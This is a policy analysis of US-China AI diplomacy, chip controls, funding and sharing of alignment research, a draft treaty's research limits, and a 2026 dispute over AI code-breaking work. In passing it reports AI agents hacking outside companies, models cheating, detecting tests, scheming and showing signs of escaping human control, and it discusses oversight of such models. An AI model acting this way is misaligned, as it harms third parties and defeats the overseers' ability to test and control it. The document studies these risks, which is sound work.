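Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Those two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They avoided their dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A hotline can therefore come shortly before a real limit, at least after a serious crisis. The first limit on AI may likewise require little inspection.

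Chinese analysts have been fairly hopeful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials and militaries as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the May summit, the AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". American and Chinese officials also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but those talks did not become a lasting series. It would be a good sign if the two governments kept meeting under the new dialogue.

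### Shenzhen, November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the American aims for the next meeting. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

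After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By the next day he was promising "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

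Bessent made the most specific claim. After returning to Washington, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

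The wording matters a great deal, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's recommendation is "involved" but is hardly making the decisions. Neither government could easily check whether the other was complying. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower promise that the White House put in writing. If the Shenzhen understanding never appears in a joint text, it will be weaker than the 2024 promise. Even a strong version would restrict only how armies use AI, leaving companies free to develop it.

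### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's top requests in September.

This is better evidence of American priorities than anything Trump said about guardrails. Bessent also said that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Relations had been tense on this point all year. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

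Xi held the meeting despite the chip controls, so the Chinese government evidently does not treat them as a reason to stop talking. That leaves room for modest agreements. China has similar leverage. During the trade war of 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. The two presidents did not settle the dispute over rare earths in Shenzhen either.

Chips may also become less useful to the United States in negotiations. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own, though he thinks those efforts are many years behind. An offer of better chips would remain very attractive for some time if he is right, but offering or withholding chips will influence China less if its manufacturers catch up sooner.

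### What Chinese officials and companies say

A few days before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

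An essay like this makes it safer for Chinese officials to raise the subject. But jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it does not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is ambiguous, and some readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of progress.

Chinese policy was already moving in this direction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. A law would be much stronger evidence than an essay, particularly if it let regulators stop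 a company from training or releasing a model. It would also give Chinese officials a way to enforce an international agreement at home.

Chinese companies seem less worried. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at the technology company Tencent calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Such companies now seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. People who expect AI to level off near human ability would see less need for a halt and would be well aware of its economic cost.

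The Chinese Foreign Ministry's dismissal of the American calls for pacing is consistent with this. Leicht and Singer attribute it partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. On that reading, Beijing objected mainly because the calls came from Americans, who stood to gain from a slowdown.

### What Washington has accepted at home

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

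1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that they will help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
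4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, and it does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

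The accord could still be useful later, because outside evaluators already familiar with these companies could do part of the checking that an international agreement would need. The text also allows for the possibility that governments will turn its measures into law.

That became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's analysis, AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races, but strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. In September, Leicht had thought Congress unlikely to act in time.

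Congress cannot negotiate with China, though. Trump will be president until January 2029, so any agreement before then needs his approval. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. Trump could make a political commitment without the Senate, but Chinese negotiators will remember that the United States abandoned its 2015 deal with Iran after a change of president. The new Congress might make a deal harder in one respect, because members of both parties have supported chip controls.

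In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said that AI was developing too fast. This gives politicians some public support for slowing it down, but people who dislike the pace of AI may also dislike selling chips to China or admitting Chinese inspectors. Polling on those terms would give better evidence of what kind of agreement could survive in American politics.

### Where the demands collide

Judging from what they have said and done, the two governments want the following:

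| Subject | United States | China | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Keep and tighten controls | Loosen controls | Very little |
| Who leads | Stay ahead | Be free to catch up | Very little |
| Freely downloadable models | Protection from Chinese models used in attacks | Share them widely and win partners | Little |
| Testing before release | Exchange methods | Set its own safety standards | Some |
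| Military use | Human involvement in major operations | AI under human control | Some, but undefined |
| Serious incidents | Prompt warnings | Prompt warnings | A good deal |

The United States and China agree most on issues where an agreement would require few concessions. Limits on development would force them to deal with the first two rows, because any limit affects who is ahead and any compute limit requires an account of who has which chips. China would have to show inspectors its chips, possibly including hundreds of thousands that smugglers brought in despite American controls. It would be very unlikely to do that if the United States could use the information to prosecute the suppliers or close the smuggling routes. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips that each side declared by a certain date.

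In a more ambitious bargain, the United States could license better chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, and stop if China shut the inspectors out. China would get computing power it wants, and the United States would learn where much of China's computing power was. The bargain would be risky for Washington because China would keep the chips already delivered if the arrangement collapsed. It would also conflict directly with the rules of 16 November. Some American proposals would instead pressure China with new trade restrictions, but that would make the complaint about containment more convincing.

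Downloadable models pose another problem because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. A limit on releasing dangerous models would therefore interfere more with China's strategy of releasing downloadable models than with the strategies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models that they can withdraw. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries but no major Western democracies, and presented it to poorer countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

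Amodei suggested at the same meeting that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with the alerts. Either order could work, but only verification would prepare them for a limit on AI development.

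### The pace of wider agreements

Negotiations among many countries are unlikely to get around these disagreements quickly. On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

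If talks on limiting AI development began in 2027 and moved at the pace of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, governments would have a draft in 2042, which is too late on most forecasts of superintelligence. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the Geneva talks work by consensus among more than a hundred countries, so one reluctant government can hold up the rest. Two governments that wanted an agreement could move much faster, and most others might then follow. But AI development is a broader subject than autonomous weapons, and it changes every few months.

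### What would change the odds

In September, the Atlantic Council advised against either relying on Trump and Xi or ruling them out, and that advice has held up well. An exchange of testing methods and a working incident channel look likely within a year or so because both governments have already asked for them. A written promise about military AI is possible. A verified limit on development looks unlikely in that time unless something changes one president's mind, because neither government has proposed one.

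A serious accident is the most obvious thing that could lead the United States and China to agree. Singer's view of China's position implies that an accident would probably have the most effect in Beijing if a Chinese model caused it. When OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in the summer, the incident led only to talks and a voluntary accord, so it may take a considerably worse one to produce a limit. But if either government thought the other had caused the damage deliberately, it might speed up its own programme.

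A forecast of whether the two countries will agree can depend mostly on the chance of a serious accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a verified limit has a 3% chance in a given year without such an accident and a 25% chance in a year with one, and that the chance of an accident is 20%. The overall chance is then 7.4% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25%), about two-thirds of which comes from the accident case. Officials would have little time to invent inspection methods after an accident, so drafting an agreement and testing inspection equipment beforehand would be worthwhile even for people who think an agreement is improbable.

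Less dramatic events would also be informative. The presidents are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will discuss the future of their tariff truce. Publishing the military understanding there, or naming the officials who will run the incident channel, would suggest that both governments mean to carry out what they have announced. If the truce collapsed, even these steps would be harder. In 2027, a Chinese AI law with powers to stop training, or an American law requiring outside tests, would give that country's government something it could credibly promise the other. Relaxing chip controls in return for inspections would be the clearest sign that a limit on development had become realistic.

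## Agreements to speed up alignment research, and rules that could slow it

A verified limit on AI development looks unlikely in the next year or so, but governments could agree to pay for more alignment research without settling who leads in AI or who has which chips. A badly drafted limit could slow alignment research, because some of it uses the same methods as capabilities research.

### Why governments may spend too little

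A published alignment method is what economists call a public good, because every developer in the world can use it without leaving less for others. The country that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit, so it may turn down projects that the world as a whole ought to fund.

If a project costs *c* and is worth *B* to the world, a country that receives a share *s* of the benefit gains by paying for it alone only if

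*sB* > *c*.

Suppose a project costs £100 million and is worth £1 billion to the world. Britain has about 3% of the world economy. If it also got 3% of the benefit, it would receive £30 million, so it would lose £70 million by paying for the whole project. If every country paid in proportion to its benefit, Britain would pay £3 million and still receive £30 million. Acting alone, Britain would fund only projects worth at least 33 times their cost to the world as a whole, while the United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would fund those worth at least four times their cost.

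This probably doesn't explain all of the underfunding. Suppose £1 billion of alignment research would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 69 million people in Britain, that would save 6,900 British lives on average. British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million when they plan roads, so the benefit to Britain alone would be nearly £14 billion. A government that believed those figures would pay without waiting for anyone else. Governments that spend little may doubt the danger, or doubt that researchers could use the money well, and sharing the cost would not remove those doubts.

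Companies fill part of the gap by paying for alignment work that makes their products more reliable, because customers want reliability. They have less reason to study faults that would appear only in systems far more capable than the ones they sell, so public money would probably add the most there.

### Why results are easier to share than limits

A country that publishes an alignment method loses little if its rival publishes nothing, whereas one that keeps to a limit falls behind if its rival secretly ignores the limit. The publishing country also gains if the rival's AI becomes easier to control. Sharing needs no inspectors, since anyone can see whether a paper has appeared.

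One side can even act alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, in the early 1960s. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards.

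But a promise to share results doesn't give anyone a reason to fund the research. It may make underfunding worse, because each government can count on reading the other's papers. Sharing some results would also reveal how a company trains its models or make AI more capable. And a method that makes a dangerous model manageable might lead a rival to release such a model sooner.

Publishing a method doesn't ensure that developers will use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

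### What rivals could work on together

American and Chinese researchers already write many AI safety papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong if rival governments cooperated too. Joint work might make the most advanced AI more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They checked four areas of research against these dangers:

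- *Verification.* Methods for confirming a claim, such as how much compute a training run used, mostly reveal what the parties have already agreed to disclose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Working together also makes each side more likely to trust the result. The main worries are that engineers may have to discuss sensitive hardware and that a rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the designs and paying people to find faults would reduce the second danger.
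- *Protocols.* These include safety frameworks, a shared definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights. They mostly write down what everyone already knows, so they reveal little and do not make AI more capable. They can still become political, because governments and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.
- *Infrastructure.* Shared computers and software would help safety researchers, but a rival could use them for other work. A joint cluster at least makes it easier to see what everyone is doing. Testing software is less risky, and the British and Singaporean programs are already in international use.
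- *Evaluations.* Jointly testing how often models produce false or biased answers gives little away. Testing whether they can help build weapons may require secret knowledge. Testers also look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model, and these can be valuable in themselves. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

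Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are the easier areas to start with, without ruling out the other two. Their reasons are convincing, but they assessed only risks, not benefits. They also all worked at Western institutions, so Chinese researchers might rank the areas differently. None of the four areas is mainly about giving a model the right aims. An agreement covering only verification and protocols would help governments check each other, but it would only indirectly bring forward the date when alignment methods are good enough (*A*).

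The Singapore Consensus covers more of the alignment problem. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, and Song and colleagues sorted the research they wanted into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting, in May 2026, led to a new version with contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab.

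Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because attempts at prevention had left gaps. They also want tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. They say competitors would lose little or nothing by sharing much of this research.

This is good evidence that American and Chinese experts can agree on what to study, but weaker evidence that their governments will pay for it, because the document is a scientific consensus that doesn't commit anyone to spending money. Agreeing on a long list of priorities is also easier than deciding which to drop when money runs short.

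### Institutes and funds

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members mostly compare ways of testing models, which is useful but only part of alignment research.

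Their budgets differ widely. In 2025 Britain's AISI had about £66 million a year, while Canada had promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The American institute, now called CAISI, received about $10 million in 2024. Each institute's budget also covers work other than alignment.

AISI's Alignment Project is probably the largest international fund specifically for alignment. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies in several countries. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. This shows that governments and competing companies can put money into the same fund without a treaty.

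The Alignment Project's £27 million is tiny compared with investment in AI. Bengio and colleagues say that this investment was on course in 2026 to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which would mean at least $400 billion. The project's funding is less than 0.01% of that. Companies do much more alignment research themselves, but governments could increase public funding many times over at negligible cost to their budgets.

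### Lessons from the human genome and CERN

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they have written a paper. The main American and British funders made rapid release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that held back its data risked losing its funding.

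Some evidence suggests that openness sped up later work. The private company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did and charged for access to the data. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these genes later attracted 20–30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start.

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, which prevents the free-riding in the British example. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

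Alignment funders could copy the genome rule most easily, by requiring researchers to publish their data, code and failed experiments quickly so that others do not repeat the failures. But alignment results can be hard to check, and some would help people build more capable AI, whereas DNA sequences were easy to check and mostly harmless to release. A sensible version of the rule would require researchers to publish enough for others to repeat the experiment, and would allow a short delay to check for dangerous uses.

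CERN's payment formula would also carry over. Its shared equipment is harder to copy, because alignment researchers most lack access to the best AI models, which companies own. Researchers using a government cluster without those models would have to study weaker ones. Large joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that the international fusion reactor ITER was nine years behind schedule in 2025 and that private companies were on track to overtake it.

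Unrelated disputes can also disrupt a shared laboratory. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Nobody can withdraw published data in the same way, which is another reason to begin with rapid release.

### When alignment research makes AI more capable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, partly as a way to teach AI goals that nobody could write down.

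Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, came out later that year, and the commercial race followed. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly, because developers had simpler techniques that worked nearly as well.

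Such a method helps on balance if it brings *A* forward by more than it brings forward *C*, the date when AI becomes dangerous. If *A* comes a year sooner and *C* three months sooner, developers gain nine months, and if the figures are reversed, they lose nine months. Nobody can measure either figure well, even afterwards, so people can reasonably disagree about the value of human feedback. The method also affects who is ahead, so a government might refuse to share it even if it thought sharing would make the world safer.

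### What the MIRI agreement would ban

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would restrict research as well as training compute, partly because progress can be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make secret training much easier before inspectors could react.

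The agreement would restrict research that:

- significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs;
- makes it possible to train dangerous AI outside monitored sites or to get around the limits;
- improves the design or manufacture of AI chips.

A Research Controls division would then classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and made it available for international review. Governments would have to stop banned work and prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

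The article on research does not exempt alignment by name. The exemption for safety tests applies only to the training limits, and would help people who test models more than people who invent new ways to train them. How the division would treat a project would depend mainly on whether it made general-purpose AI more capable. These are likely outcomes under the text:

| Alignment project | Likely treatment | Reason |
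|---|---|---|
| Studying the internals of an existing model | Unrestricted | It trains no new model |
| Training an existing model on stories about well-behaved AIs | Probably unrestricted | It changes the model's behaviour more than its abilities |
| Inventing a better form of human-feedback training | Controlled or banned | It would probably make models more capable |
| Training small agents on long tasks to see if they seek power | Unclear | Developers could use the same methods to build better agents |
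| Training a very large new model to look for hidden aims | Banned without an exemption | It would exceed the compute limit |

Compute would rarely be the obstacle for small projects. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the level at which developers must ask permission.

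The treaty text covers research that would "significantly" increase capabilities, but according to the commentary, the ban would need to cover all research that *might* increase them. A cautious official who followed the commentary could restrict a large part of alignment research. The director-general could also change the boundary overnight, using emergency powers that cover research as well as compute. Researchers might avoid borderline projects even if the division would have allowed them.

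A list of permitted alignment methods, with a deadline for decisions on new ones, would reduce this problem. Funding would also help. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets governments contribute voluntarily to alignment and interpretability research, but the budget clause in the later agreement omits this. Some governments would free-ride on a voluntary fund anyway, so a treaty that gave researchers more time to work on alignment would do better to require members to fund some of that work.

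### Would researchers have the models they need?

Some people oppose a halt because it would deprive alignment researchers of the models they most need to study. Researchers could not have learned much about scheming from the models of 2020, which could not scheme, and a halt would prevent them from seeing faults that appear only in the next generation. They would also have weaker AI assistants than they otherwise would, just as automated researchers have begun to produce useful results. Companies also pay for much of today's alignment research out of the business that a halt would restrict.

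Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use, including the 50 to 100 that, by their mid-2025 count, had already exceeded their limit on new training. Nobody understands these models well. Researchers could spend years working out why they cheat, when they detect that they are being tested, and whether any method can reliably identify their aims. And the ideal model for studying a dangerous fault may be one nobody should build yet.

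A halt would also free many skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025. If half of them moved to alignment, they would do 10,000 person-years of work in four years, which is Dearnaley's middle estimate for all the alignment research since 2001. They could be paid to switch, much as an international centre funded peaceful research by former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994 so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But not everyone who is good at building AI would be good at aligning it, and governments would have to find the money.

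This reply would weaken as a halt went on and researchers had less left to learn from the existing models. It also depends on access, because most of the best models are closed and researchers outside the companies cannot examine their internals. A halt might speed up alignment research for several years if it required companies to give independent researchers secure access. Without that requirement, it could slow the research from the start.

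### The dispute over code-breaking research

A dispute in December 2026 was an early sign of how a government might restrain a line of AI research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies had been telling American officials since the summer that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

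On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged operators of national security systems to switch at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

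Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. Her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between being careful about what to disclose and slowing discovery. She wants companies to report dangerous findings privately and give people time to fix their systems. But people trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

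The events partly support her. If two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, a third group probably could too. But both companies were testing unreleased models that few others could match, so a pause might still have gained some time and left less for a spy to steal.

Her argument applies well to most alignment research. Finding a fault in a model early gives developers time to fix it, just as finding a weak code early gives people time to replace it. The argument applies less well to building more capable AI, where the discovery itself may be the danger and there is no safer replacement ready. An international agreement would also change the part of her argument about adversaries, because it would bind them too.

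Officials made their requests in private, and outsiders still cannot tell who complied. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem. Secrecy made sense while attackers did not know about the weaknesses, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement with China, which would need to see what American companies had stopped doing.

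A pause in code-breaking research would have an obvious end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, and a government could lift the pause once the most important systems elsewhere had moved too. Nobody has yet described a comparable end point for alignment.
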